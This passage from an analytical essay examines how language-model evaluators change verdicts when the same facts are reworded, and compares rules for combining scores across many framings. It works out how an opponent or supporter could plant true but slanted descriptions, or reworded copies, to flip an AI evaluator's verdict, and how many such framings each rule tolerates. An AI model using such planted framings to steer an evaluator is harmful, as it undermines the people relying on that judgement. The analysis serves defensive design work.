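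| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | Reject | Approve | 90% | Approve |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | Approve | Approve | 92% | Approve |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | Reject | Reject | 68% | Approve |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | Reject | Approve | 34% | Reject |

Without cards, unanimity rejects the safe option for four of the six models, and the mean rule rejects it for one. With four cards, unanimity rejects it for one model, and the mean rule rejects it for none.

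Much of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from a single sentence, "400 people will die for certain". The gain version of that scenario said only that 200 people would be saved, so the two may not be quite equivalent. The models may also have recognised the famous problem from their training data. When Chandramouli and Gernand excluded the outbreak scenario, the gap for these two models was 3 points or less whenever they could read cards. For some models the gap also depended heavily on the exact sentences. Without cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points across paraphrases that kept the same gain or loss wording.

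They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had read at most one card, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent of the time in the loss scenarios. Decisions made after reading more showed no clear difference. However, the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios, and the students chose how much to read, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone.

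In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a less artificial task than choosing a gamble. They asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, wording the same odds in two ways. For example, someone is thinking of putting $8,000 of their savings into a friend's startup. One wording gives "a 60% chance" that it turns out well, and the other gives a 40 percent chance that it doesn't. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6 percent.

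The 32.4 percent figure overstates how often a change of wording affects approval. If "uncertain" counts as not approving, most of the 2,153 changes don't affect approval, because 1,301 of them went from uncertain to no. The transition counts imply that exactly one of the two wordings got a yes in 11 to 13 percent of comparisons. Unanimity rejects all of these cases. The mean rule approves most of them if we score yes as 100, uncertain as 50 and no as 0, and set the threshold just above 50, because a yes and an uncertain average 75.

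The models also rated the risk of each decision from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised this rating by only 0.285 points on average, which fits the suggestion that many changed answers reflect small changes in judgement. Noise alone doesn't explain the changes, because in a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 34.3 percent of the time between wordings but only 7.1 percent when the same wording was repeated.

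### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, may be less susceptible to changes in wording. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, the conversational models were sensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, and the reasoning models were not, at least in the configurations tested. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested all answered without reasoning first.

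Wang and Zhang's results point the same way. When answers showed no reasoning, the models chose B 5.4 percent of the time under the first version and 81.1 percent under the second. When answers showed reasoning, they chose B 0.3 and 25.4 percent of the time. The comparison was exploratory and didn't control which models reasoned, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each changed their advice in about a third of comparisons. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, had the lowest rate of the seven models, but it was still 21.6 percent. Perhaps this is because a gamble with stated odds reduces to the same arithmetic under either wording, while no calculation settles whether to invest in a friend's startup. Judging a future is more like the startup decision.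 Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may be different for the strongest models now.

### Leading questions, emphasis and added facts

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models many versions of the same question about a fixed set of facts. In one case, a person wants to sue a shop that has closed, and the right answer is that this is a courts question. The versions included "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and "Is this a consumer question?" Each case had about 63 yes-or-no questions, and most also had about 33 multiple-choice questions.

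On the yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 52 to 61 percent, and none got every question right for any case. These results are weak evidence about framing. Guessing would average 50 percent, so the models were doing badly to begin with. As with unanimity over many framings, even a model that was right 95 percent of the time would rarely get all 63 questions right unless its errors clustered.

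The multiple-choice results are more informative. The models again averaged 48 to 60 percent, but they got every question right in between 1.4 and 35.2 percent of cases. Phi-4 did best, with an average of 59.7 percent and every question right in 35.2 percent of cases. If we count a right answer as a yes, unanimity would pass those 35.2 percent. Kim and colleagues don't report how many cases fell just short, but Phi-4's two figures imply that a rule requiring 80 percent yeses would pass between 35 and 66 percent of cases, and the mean rule between 35 and 84 percent.

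Some of the versions come closer to selecting facts, because they highlighted evidence that favoured a wrong answer while keeping the full case in view. The models got 67 to 85 percent of these right when the multiple-choice question was neutral. When the question named the wrong answer, with no evidence attached, they got 28 to 61 percent right. Accuracy was thus far lower with leading questions than with slanted emphasis. Oddly, the models also did worse on neutral questions with no highlighted evidence (55 to 62 percent). The highlighted passages may have helped them in some way, which makes the result hard to interpret.

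Framings that appeal to values seem to have a larger effect than ordinary paraphrases. In the three models that Hwang and colleagues studied most closely, retelling a scenario to bring out a particular value reversed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, compared with 18 to 22 percent for paraphrases. Stressing short-term or long-term consequences reversed 23 to 38 percent, and more vivid wording reversed no more than paraphrases did. Their headline average of 28.6 percent is also Llama's overall figure; Mistral's is 21.9 percent and Qwen's is 32.3 percent. They designed the framings to push each model away from its original decision, so framings written without that aim would probably reverse fewer decisions.

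Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that deeper changes to a story altered more verdicts than superficial ones. Surface edits changed 7.5 percent of moral verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 percent range in which the models' verdicts changed without any edits. Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. A reader may reasonably trust a narrator less when the narrator is one of the parties, so some of these changes in verdict could be justified.

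None of these studies tested a description that is true but leaves facts out, such as one that omits the drowned villages. The closest test used Chandramouli and Gernand's cards, most of which counted against the gamble. Under loss wording, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 5 percent of the time without cards and 68 percent with four, while GPT-4.1 went from 38 to 96 percent. The procedure also changed when cards were available, which may explain part of the rise. Still, added facts seem able to change a verdict as much as any rewording.

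### Attempts to reduce the effect

The most successful simple remedy was to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure in one sentence. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote each question this way, the share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the rate at which each model's own answers disagreed. Telling the models to look past the wording and consider the underlying probabilities reduced the share only to 22.8 percent.

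*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) reports a similar result for social bias. It compared questions that put the same stereotype in a positive or a negative form, such as whether men are more rational or women more emotional, though these are arguably two different claims. Existing prompts against bias made eight models less biased overall but often left a gap in bias between the two forms. *DeFrame* instead had the model consider the opposite form, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise its first response, which reduced the gap by 92 percent on average on one standard test.

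In Hwang and colleagues' study, asking models to be objective raised reversals from between 22 and 32 percent to between 51 and 53 percent. Two unrelated answers to a yes-or-no question would differ about half the time, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the models' decisions altogether. Asking them to reason before deciding also increased reversals. Reversals fell when the study changed the models' internal calculations, pushing them towards a direction associated with the model's stated values and removing the directions most affected by vividness and time. Combined with a prompt about core values, this lowered reversals to between 13 and 21 percent, but it requires access to the model's internals.

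Giving the models more information narrowed the gap less reliably. All six models Chandramouli and Gernand tested had a smaller gap with two cards than with none, but the gap grew again with four cards for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. The cards described outcomes as both gains and losses, so some of the improvement may again have come from seeing both wordings.

This suggests that, instead of averaging the scores from mere rewordings, we could combine the rewordings into one description that gives both sides of each figure. An aggregation rule then has to deal only with framings that differ in what they mention. The verdicts will be more consistent but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, not necessarily better.

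### What these rates would mean for the rules

None of these studies compared the rules or asked an evaluator to judge descriptions of whole futures, but their rates can still give a sense of scale. Suppose every future is acceptable and the evaluator reads each one under 20 framings. The number of rejections then depends on how often two framings produce different verdicts and on whether the failures are scattered across many futures or concentrated in a few.

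If disagreements between framings are scattered across futures, each future has the same small chance f of failing under any framing, independently of the other framings. Two framings then disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), and setting this equal to the measured disagreement rate gives f. If disagreements are concentrated, most futures pass under every framing, and a few unstable ones pass under each framing only half the time. Two framings disagree about an unstable future half the time, so the share of unstable futures is twice the measured disagreement rate.

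| Change in the description | Two framings disagree | Unanimity rejects, if scattered | 80% share rejects, if scattered | Either rule rejects, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% | 55% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Gain or loss wording, in advice | About 12% | 73% | 0.7% | 24% |
| Point of view | 24.3% | 95% | 14% | About 48% |
| Appeal to a value | About 40% | 99.8% | 69% | 80% |

If failures are scattered, requiring 80 percent instead of unanimity would approve nearly all the acceptable futures that unanimity rejects in the first two rows. It would approve almost none of those unanimity rejects if failures are concentrated, because a future that passes under half its framings is well below 80 percent. The mean rule, applied to the votes, rejects at most 1 percent if failures are scattered and between 6 and 33 percent if they are concentrated.

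Real failures seem to be closer to the concentrated pattern. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B answered every multiple-choice question correctly for 40 percent of cases. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so for fewer than one case in a million. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly found that changed verdicts cluster in ambiguous disputes. However, the unstable futures in the table are an extreme case. If they passed in 90 percent of their framings instead of half, a rule requiring at least 80 percent of framings to pass would approve about 96 percent of them, while unanimity would still reject most.

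## What a person who supplies descriptions can do to each rule

A change of description can reverse a verdict by accident, but someone can also reverse it on purpose by adding *planted framings*, which are true descriptions that they expect the evaluator to like or dislike. Because these framings are true, checking the facts won't remove them. In the flooded valley example, the construction company could describe the fishing on the new lake, and a rival with a competing plan could describe the drowned villages.

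An opponent may try to block a future that would otherwise pass, and a supporter may try to get one approved that would otherwise fail. A rule that resists one of these attacks is often weak against the other.

### How many planted framings each attack needs

Suppose ten honest framings each give a future a score of 80, and an opponent adds framings that give it 0. Or suppose ten honest framings each give a future 40, and a supporter adds framings that give it 100. In both cases, all framings have equal weight and the bar for approval is 50.

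| Rule | Planted 0s that sink a future with ten honest 80s | Planted 100s that pass a future with ten honest 40s |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | No number is enough |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.05 | 1 | 8 |
| Worst 30% | 2 | 30 |
| 80% share | 3 | 40 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.02 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 7 | 2 |

In the row for the worst-30-percent average, one planted 0 brings the number of framings to 11, and 30 percent of 11 is 3.3. The lowest 3.3 framings are the 0 and 2.3 of the 80s. They average 184/3.3, or 55.8, so the future passes. With two planted 0s there are 12 framings, and the lowest 3.6 are both 0s and 1.6 of the 80s. They average 128/3.6, or 35.6, so the future fails.

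In the other direction, the planted 100s have no effect until the lowest 30 percent of the list contains more than the ten honest framings. To average 50, that group must contain two 100s along with the ten 40s. Those 12 framings are 30 percent of a list of 40, so the supporter has to plant 30.

The two columns are not directly comparable, because 80 is 30 points above the bar and 40 is only 10 points below it. A future with ten honest scores of 20 is also 30 points from the bar. Under the mean rule, a supporter needs six planted 100s to pass it, close to the seven 0s needed to reject a future scored 80.

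Adding honest framings makes approval harder to block under every rule except unanimity. When the number of honest framings scoring 80 rises from ten to 100, an opponent must plant 13 framings scoring 0 to block approval under the worst-30-percent average, 26 under the 80 percent share and 61 under the mean, but still only one under unanimity.

Scores of 0 and 100 are the worst case, since few people could write a true description that an evaluator hates completely. If the opponent's descriptions score 30 instead of 0, the opponent needs 16 of them to get the future rejected under the mean and 10 under the soft minimum at β = 0.02. The opponent still needs three under the 80 percent share and one under unanimity, because any score below the bar counts as a no under both rules.

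However, the protection from counting votes doesn't depend on by how much the honest framings pass. If they all score 55, a single 0 is enough to reject the future under the worst-30-percent average or the soft minimum at β = 0.02, and two are enough under the mean. Under the 80 percent share, it again takes three.

If a rule counts votes and the required share is 80 percent, planted framings must make up more than 20 percent of the list to overturn a unanimous yes, and at least 80 percent to overturn a unanimous no. Each percentage point added to the required share lowers the first figure by one point and raises the second by one point.

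### How far one framing can move the result

The table depends on the scores chosen, but some limits hold for any scores. If n framings are equally weighted and the scores have a range of R (100 here), changing one score moves the mean by at most R/n.

For the worst-fraction average with fraction α, the limit is R/(αn) when αn is at least 1. The imagined opponent who moves weight between framings can't give any framing more than 1/(αn). Changing one score therefore moves the weighted average by at most R/(αn) for any weights the opponent can choose, so the lowest of these averages can't move further than that either. If αn is below 1, the result is simply the lowest score, and the limit is R.

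For the soft minimum, the largest possible change is

(1/β) ln(1 + (exp(βR) − 1)/n),

which happens when all the scores are perfect and one of them drops to the bottom of the scale.

The required-share rule has no comparable limit. Under an 80 percent share, the third-lowest of ten scores decides the result. If a future has eight scores of 100 and two of 0, the deciding score is 100. Changing one of the 100s to a 0 lowers the deciding score to 0.

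| Result | Largest change from one score, 10 framings | Largest change from one score, 100 framings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.02 | 24.7 | 3.1 |
| Worst 30% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.05 | 55.1 | 18.1 |
| Deciding score under an 80% share | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest score | 100 | 100 |

A supporter who can add framings but can't change existing ones has much less influence over the soft minimum. The soft minimum averages the terms exp(−βs). A new framing adds another positive term and increases the number of terms from n to n + 1. Even if the new term were zero, the average would only shrink by a factor of n/(n + 1). One favourable framing therefore raises an equally weighted soft minimum by at most

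(1/β) ln((n + 1)/n),

however high it scores. With ten framings this is 4.8 points at β = 0.02 and 1.9 points at β = 0.05. An opponent who adds one 0 to ten 80s lowers the result by 15.4 and 35.4 points respectively.

By the same argument, adding m favourable framings to a list of n raises the soft minimum by at most (1/β) ln((n + m)/n). At β = 0.05, raising it by 30 points requires a list at least 4.5 times as long. This requirement slows a supporter down but doesn't stop them. At β = 0.02, planting 28 framings that each score 100 is enough to pass a future that scores 0 under all ten honest framings.

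### The breakdown point and the conflict in finance

Statisticians often measure resistance to bad data by the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to push a result as far as they like. If scores had no lower limit, one low score could pull the mean, the soft minimum or the worst-fraction average down to any level, so each would have a breakdown point of 1/n with n scores. Pulling the third-lowest of ten scores down to any level would take three corrupted scores.

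In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) took 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives and recalculated its risk after adding one more. Before the addition, value-at-risk at the 99 percent level was about $8.9 million and expected shortfall about $9.3 million. The extra scenario can move value-at-risk only as far as the next loss in the list, but expected shortfall keeps rising as the added loss grows. Expected shortfall here is the average of the ten worst losses, so adding a loss of $20 million would raise it by roughly $1.1 million.

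They then prove that this sensitivity conflicts with *subadditivity*, the part of coherence which requires that merging two portfolios never creates more risk than they had separately. They consider risk measures that put the outcomes in order and take a weighted average, with the weights depending only on the position in the order. Translated into scores, the argument has three steps:

1. Such a measure is subadditive only if a lower score never gets less weight than a higher one.
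2. It is robust, meaning that a small change in the distribution of scores has only a small effect on the estimates, only if the scores at both extremes get no weight at all.
3. If the lowest scores get no weight, the first condition implies that no score gets any, which is impossible.

Cont and colleagues think regulators should take robustness as seriously as coherence. They list several reasons for giving up subadditivity, including a study that found value-at-risk to be subadditive in most practical applications. For framings, subadditivity matters mainly when someone averages several evaluators' scores before applying the rule, so losing it seems minor if there is only one evaluator.

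The second step is so strict that even the ordinary mean fails it, because the mean gives some weight to the extremes. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that this strictness makes it the wrong test for risk. Two distributions can be close by the standard that Cont and colleagues use and still have completely different extreme losses, so a measure that passes must be largely insensitive to the losses people worry about most. They propose degrees of robustness instead of a single pass or fail.

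Bounded scores make the conflict much milder. If scores run from 0 to 100 and someone corrupts a fraction ε of the framings, the mean moves by at most 100ε and the worst-fraction average by at most 100ε/α. Both bounds shrink to zero as ε does. More generally, *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) states that expected shortfall is continuous on any "uniformly integrable" set of distributions. Any set of distributions confined to a fixed range is uniformly integrable.

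A quantile, by contrast, is continuous only where the distribution has no gap, and a bounded scale doesn't prevent gaps. The required-share rule's deciding score can therefore jump even on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the example with eight 100s and two 0s. The worst-fraction average doesn't jump this way, but it is still sensitive if α is small. At α = 5 percent, corrupting 2 percent of the framings can move it by 40 points.

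*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) describes a compromise from finance called *median shortfall*, which takes the median of the worst cases instead of their mean. It cites an argument that a risk measure must be robust if a regulator imposes it on others, and anyone who judges futures that other people want approved is in the same position. But the median of the lowest 30 percent of scores is the score at about the 15th percentile, so when applied to framings, median shortfall is the required-share rule with a share of about 85 percent.

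Cont and colleagues suggest leaving out the most extreme cases and averaging the next ones. For example, a rule could ignore the lowest 10 percent of scores and average the following 30 percent. Someone would then have to plant three 0s to get the future with ten honest 80s rejected, compared with two under the worst-30-percent average. To get the future with ten honest 40s approved, they would have to plant 19 scores of 100, compared with 30. But the rule may ignore the only score that reveals a disaster.

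Another approach is to limit the influence of planted data before being cautious about the rest. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that methods related to CVaR give extra weight to extreme data points and so can amplify the harm from corrupted ones. They assume an adversary who inspects the training data and replaces a fixed fraction of it. Their method uses robust estimates to limit the adversary's influence, and separately guards against conditions changing after training. For a class of prediction problems, they prove that the error grows only with the square root of the corrupted fraction. The equivalent for descriptions would be to settle which ones may enter the list, and with what weights, before applying a rule that emphasises low scores.

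### Counting the same description many times

An attacker can add descriptions to the list without adding new facts. Bernheim and Rangel object to following whichever choice is more common, partly because anyone can multiply the variations of a situation, so we can't simply count them. For example, an attacker can reword "One in ten households loses its home" as "a tenth of the valley's families must leave" and then as "for every nine families who stay, one has to go", and each version is a separate entry in the list.

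In the earlier tables, future A has nine scores of 80 and one of 5, and future B has nine scores of 46 and one of 100. Suppose someone adds rewordings of the framing with the outlying score, each with the same score as the original.

| Rule | Copies of the damning framing that sink A | Copies of the flattering framing that pass B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Already fails | No number is enough |
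| Worst 30% | 1 | 23 |
| 80% share | 2 | 35 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 6 | Already passes |

Adding exact copies of a description can change the verdict under every rule except unanimity, which depends only on the lowest score. Rewordings can change the verdict even under unanimity. If the evaluator's scores vary slightly with the wording, twenty rewordings of a description that usually scores 52 will probably include one that scores below 50.

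Voting theorists have studied the same problem in online polls, where one person can vote under several names. They call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by doing this. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short argument that the result of such a rule can depend only on which votes occur, not on how often, if the rule also satisfies *participation*, meaning that casting a vote never hurts the voter. A voter can't gain by repeating their vote, because the rule is false-name-proof, and can't lose by it, because of participation, so the repetition makes no difference.

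When the only votes are yes and no, this leaves very few rules. A list can contain only yeses, only noes, or a mixture, so rules that follow unanimous votes can differ only in how they treat a mixture. They can reject every mixture, which is unanimity, or approve every mixture, which makes a single yes enough. *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2023) proves a similar result for groups that choose any number of items from a set. If nobody can gain by voting insincerely or repeatedly, and every selection is possible, each item must require either one vote or everyone's vote.

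Letting the rule choose at random doesn't help much. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* shows that with two options, the best rule that resists extra votes and treats both options alike chooses the option everyone prefers, if there is one, and otherwise flips a coin.

These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that each extra vote costs c, on a scale where getting one's preferred option is worth 1. The best rule then chooses the leading option with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), capped at 1, and always chooses a unanimous option. At c = 0.15, an option that leads by four votes to two wins with probability 0.8. As the number of voters grows, this rule almost always agrees with the majority.

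Charging for descriptions might work the same way, but the charge would have to be large compared with what the supplier stands to gain. If approval is worth $1 million to a company and another description costs it $100, c is 0.0001, and the rule leaves the outcome partly to chance unless one side leads by at least 5,000. A language model can reword a description for far less than $100.

The protection weakens further when voters can split the cost of extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer also work out the best rule for this case. At c = 0.1, if each option has the support of at least a third of the voters, this rule goes against the majority at least 40 percent of the time in large elections.

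### Weighting similar framings as a group

The most direct remedy for copied descriptions is to make them share a weight. If all the descriptions of the drowned villages together count as one framing, rewording them a hundred times gives them no extra weight under any rule that uses the weights. Averaging within the group also helps unanimity, because one unfavorable wording can no longer block a future on its own.

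It is hard to decide which descriptions belong in a group. With a sharp boundary, a description just different enough to fall outside the group gets a full weight of its own. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) avoids boundaries by treating items as points and weighting them by the distances between them. Its main application is combining tests of machine-learning models, where several tests may measure nearly the same thing.

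They find that three natural requirements conflict: points in symmetrical positions should get equal weights, a cluster should keep the same total weight when copies are added to it, and almost identical points should get almost identical weights.

Suppose one framing is about the water supply, three nearly identical framings are about the villages, and each topic gets half the total weight. If the three village framings are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. Both cases are possible however similar the three framings are, so a tiny change in wording can move a framing's weight from a sixth to a quarter. In the second case, one framing also gets twice the weight of others that are nearly identical to it.

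Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore relax the second requirement so that adding a copy may change the weights of nearby points but must leave the weights of distant points almost unchanged. They construct such weightings for points in Euclidean space and give algorithms that approximate them. They also criticize an earlier method by Procaccia and colleagues, designed for human feedback on language models, because it can give close neighbours completely different weights.

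All of this requires a measure of distance, which the user has to choose. The choice matters a great deal for framings. "The residents move out before the flood" and "the residents move out after the flood" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies and make them share a weight. A measure based on facts would keep them apart, but someone would have to decide which facts are different enough to count separately.

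Grouping also does nothing about planted framings that are truly different. The construction company could describe the fishing on the new lake, then the boating, the birdlife and the lakeside hotels. Each description adds a new fact and could get its own weight unless someone decides that they all belong under recreation.

### Drawing framings from a fixed source

Another remedy is to stop interested parties from adding to the list. Before anyone proposes a future, the organisers could fix a large source of framings, such as a set of question templates or a panel of writers, and then draw from it at random. Suppliers then can't gain by multiplying copies, because they can't add them to the source.

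If some planted framings get into the source anyway, the damage depends on the rule. Suppose 5 percent of the framings in the source are damning, and the evaluator reads 20 drawn at random and approves the future under every honest one. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one is damning, so unanimity usually rejects the future. A rule that requires 80 percent approval rejects it only if at least five are damning, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time.

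Random draws can also miss something important. If only 2 percent of the source mentions the villages, a random sample of 20 has a 67 percent chance of leaving them out. The organisers must also draw only one sample. Under unanimity, the future in the previous example has a 36 percent chance of passing with each sample, so a supporter who could quietly draw ten samples would almost certainly get an approval.

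Someone still has to choose what the source contains. It could include framings in proportion to how often people meet them in ordinary life, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer can depend on the method of counting. For people who overvalue immediate rewards, counting the points in time from which they could view a decision favours the patient choice, while counting how often they face each kind of decision might favour the impatient one. A random draw treats every framing in the source fairly, but choosing the source also determines how much weight each framing gets.

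### Equal numbers from opposing sides

Courts and public debates usually let both sides speak. If supporters and opponents of a future can each add the same number of framings, neither can win by adding more than the other. But whether their framings cancel out depends on the rule.

Suppose ten honest framings of a future score 80, and someone adds pairs of framings, one opposing that scores 0 and one supporting that scores 100. Each pair averages 50, exactly the threshold for approval, so no number of pairs can make the future fail under the mean rule. The same is true under a simple majority of votes. One pair is enough to make it fail under unanimity, two under the worst-30-percent average, four under the 80 percent share and five under the soft minimum at β = 0.02. If the honest framings score 40 instead, no number of pairs can make the future pass under any of these rules.

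The stricter rules require more evidence for approval than for rejection, so equal numbers of descriptions from each side favour the opponents. Under the mean, the two sides cancel out only if the bar is halfway between their scores. With a bar of 65, six pairs would pull the mean below the bar for the future with honest scores of 80.

Combining a low limit on what each side can add with enough honest framings is more reliable. If each side may add b framings, a future that passes under every honest framing is still approved under the 80 percent share rule, provided there are at least 3b honest framings. The worst-30-percent average requires nearly 7b honest framings when their scores are all 80.

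Someone still has to decide who the sides are. Flooding the valley would affect the households that lose their homes, city residents who need water, farmers downstream and the taxpayers who pay for the dam. Giving the construction company and its rival equal numbers of framings could leave most of these people with no one to describe the future from their position.

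## Whether a lone damning description is a mistake or a discovery

Even if nobody plants a description, a future may score badly under one description and well under all the others. Futures A and D both have nine scores of 80 and one of 5. In A the low score is a mistake, and in D it reflects a flaw that the other nine descriptions missed. Every rule so far gives the two futures the same verdict, as would any other formula that uses only the scores.

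A rule that uses only scores assigns one verdict to each list of scores. A and D have the same list, so they get the same verdict. Since A should pass and D should fail, the rule is wrong about exactly one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If a rule approves this list with probability x, it wrongly rejects A with probability 1 − x and wrongly approves D with probability x, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. To do better, a rule has to use something besides the scores, such as what the damning framing described or why the evaluator disliked it.

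### Betting on the lone objection

Anyone who relies on scores alone is therefore betting on how often a lone objection is right. Let r be the share of futures with these scores that are in fact unacceptable, and suppose a false approval costs K times as much as a false rejection. If a false rejection costs 1, approving all of these futures costs rK per future on average, and rejecting them all costs 1 − r. Approval is the better bet if

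r < 1/(1 + K).

| Cost of a false approval, in false rejections (K) | Approve if the share of lone objections that are right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the lone objection is right for 50 out of 1,000 such futures, and approving a bad future is K times as bad as rejecting a good one. If K is 10, approving them all gives a total loss of 500 and rejecting them all gives 950, so approving is better. Rejecting is better once K exceeds 19.

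r is hard to estimate because it depends on how flaws show up in descriptions. In the earlier example, each framing independently passed an acceptable future with probability 0.95 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.6. With ten framings, an acceptable future gets exactly one no 31.5 percent of the time, and an unacceptable one 4.0 percent of the time. If half of all futures are acceptable, r is about 11 percent, and approval is the better choice if K is below 7.8.

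Now suppose that each unacceptable future has a single flaw, which exactly one of the ten framings mentions. That framing always gets a no, and each of the other nine gets a yes with probability 0.95, as it would for an acceptable future. An unacceptable future then gets exactly one no 63 percent of the time, so r rises to 67 percent. Rejection is now the better choice even if both errors are equally bad. A lone objection is therefore stronger evidence of a real flaw when only one framing could have revealed that flaw than when several would have.

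### The case for dropping the worst scores

Machine-learning researchers have the most experience with the first kind of situation. Training a model on the fraction of examples where it performs worst is meant to protect small groups that training on the average would neglect. But Zhai, Dan and colleagues found in *DORO* (2021) that this often works badly, because errors in the data also end up in that fraction.

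They first trained models on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. Two cautious methods, one based on CVaR, were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served of four groups defined by race and sex. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training, although the losses they were minimising fell steadily.

Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 cases it fitted worst, five times in all. Without these 1,000 cases, the cautious methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, while the cautious methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

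Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, concedes that the 1,000 removed cases were not all outliers, and offers the flipped labels as further support. The flipped labels show that wrong labels can ruin CVaR training, but not how many of the original hard cases were mislabeled and how many were unusual people whose outcomes the model had failed to predict correctly.

DORO's remedy is to drop a small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each step, then train on the worst of those that remain. This table shows the accuracy for the worst-served group in three datasets:

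| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Recognising blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Recognising toxic comments (CivilComments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on COMPAS is tiny, and on CivilComments the 95 percent intervals for CVaR with and without trimming overlap. Trimming also made training more stable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy over the course of training fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points, though it was only 0.7 with ordinary training.

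In one experiment on CelebA, trimming 0.5 percent of the examples worked best, and trimming too many lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. The smallest group is only about 0.8 percent of the dataset, so a slightly larger trim could in principle remove the whole group. Zhai and colleagues chose their settings using validation data labeled by group. Someone judging futures would need a similar record of past futures and the right verdict on each. With ten framings, the smallest possible trim is 10 percent of the list, which is 20 times the fraction that worked best on CelebA.

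The problem also affects methods other than CVaR. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, tested a method that uses an exponential to give bad results more weight, much as the soft minimum does. When they replaced 5 percent of the data in a simple prediction task with outliers, the method became unstable on new data and did worse than ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. Filtering out the worst-fitting observations at each step made it better than least squares again.

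More recent work extends trimming to models that predict how long people will survive. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, simulated 3,000 training cases, 90 percent from a large group, 8 percent from a small one and 2 percent from an outlier distribution. They measured how often a model correctly predicted which of two people would survive longer, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard model scored about 0.55 for its worse-served group. Focusing on the worst tenth of cases made the results fluctuate widely, but first trimming 5 percent of cases stabilized them and raised that group's score to nearly 0.70.

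Their results on real patients are more mixed. They contaminated the training data by reversing some patients' predicted risks and generating new survival times from the reversed risks. In a breast cancer dataset, with simple linear models, trimming raised the worst group's score from 0.50 under the standard model to 0.61. In the other dataset, the score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, well within the variation between runs, while a standard measure of overall prediction error worsened from 0.100 to 0.119.

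In the tests with flipped labels or artificial outliers, the experimenters knew the strange cases were wrong because they had made them wrong. These tests are a good reason to trim when r is known to be low, but we can't use them to find r for descriptions of futures.

### What trimming does to A, C and D

With ten framings, the trimmed rule from the previous section drops the lowest score and averages the next three. The table compares this with dropping no scores and dropping two.

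| Future | Right verdict | Average of the lowest three | After dropping one | After dropping two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| C | Reject | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| D | Reject | 55 | 80 | 80 |

At a bar of 50, dropping the lowest score changes no verdicts here, but A now passes by 30 points instead of 5. The extra margin matters for a sound future with lower scores. If the nine favourable framings gave 55 instead of 80, the future would fail with an average of 38.3 when no score is dropped, and pass with 55 when the lowest is dropped. C still fails because three framings reveal its flaw, but it would pass if the rule dropped two of them.

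D gets the same extra margin as A, although D's low score is the only accurate one. The proof also applies to DORO, because DORO trims examples based only on their losses. If a mislabelled photograph and a correctly labelled one from a rare group have the same loss, DORO has no basis for keeping one over the other.

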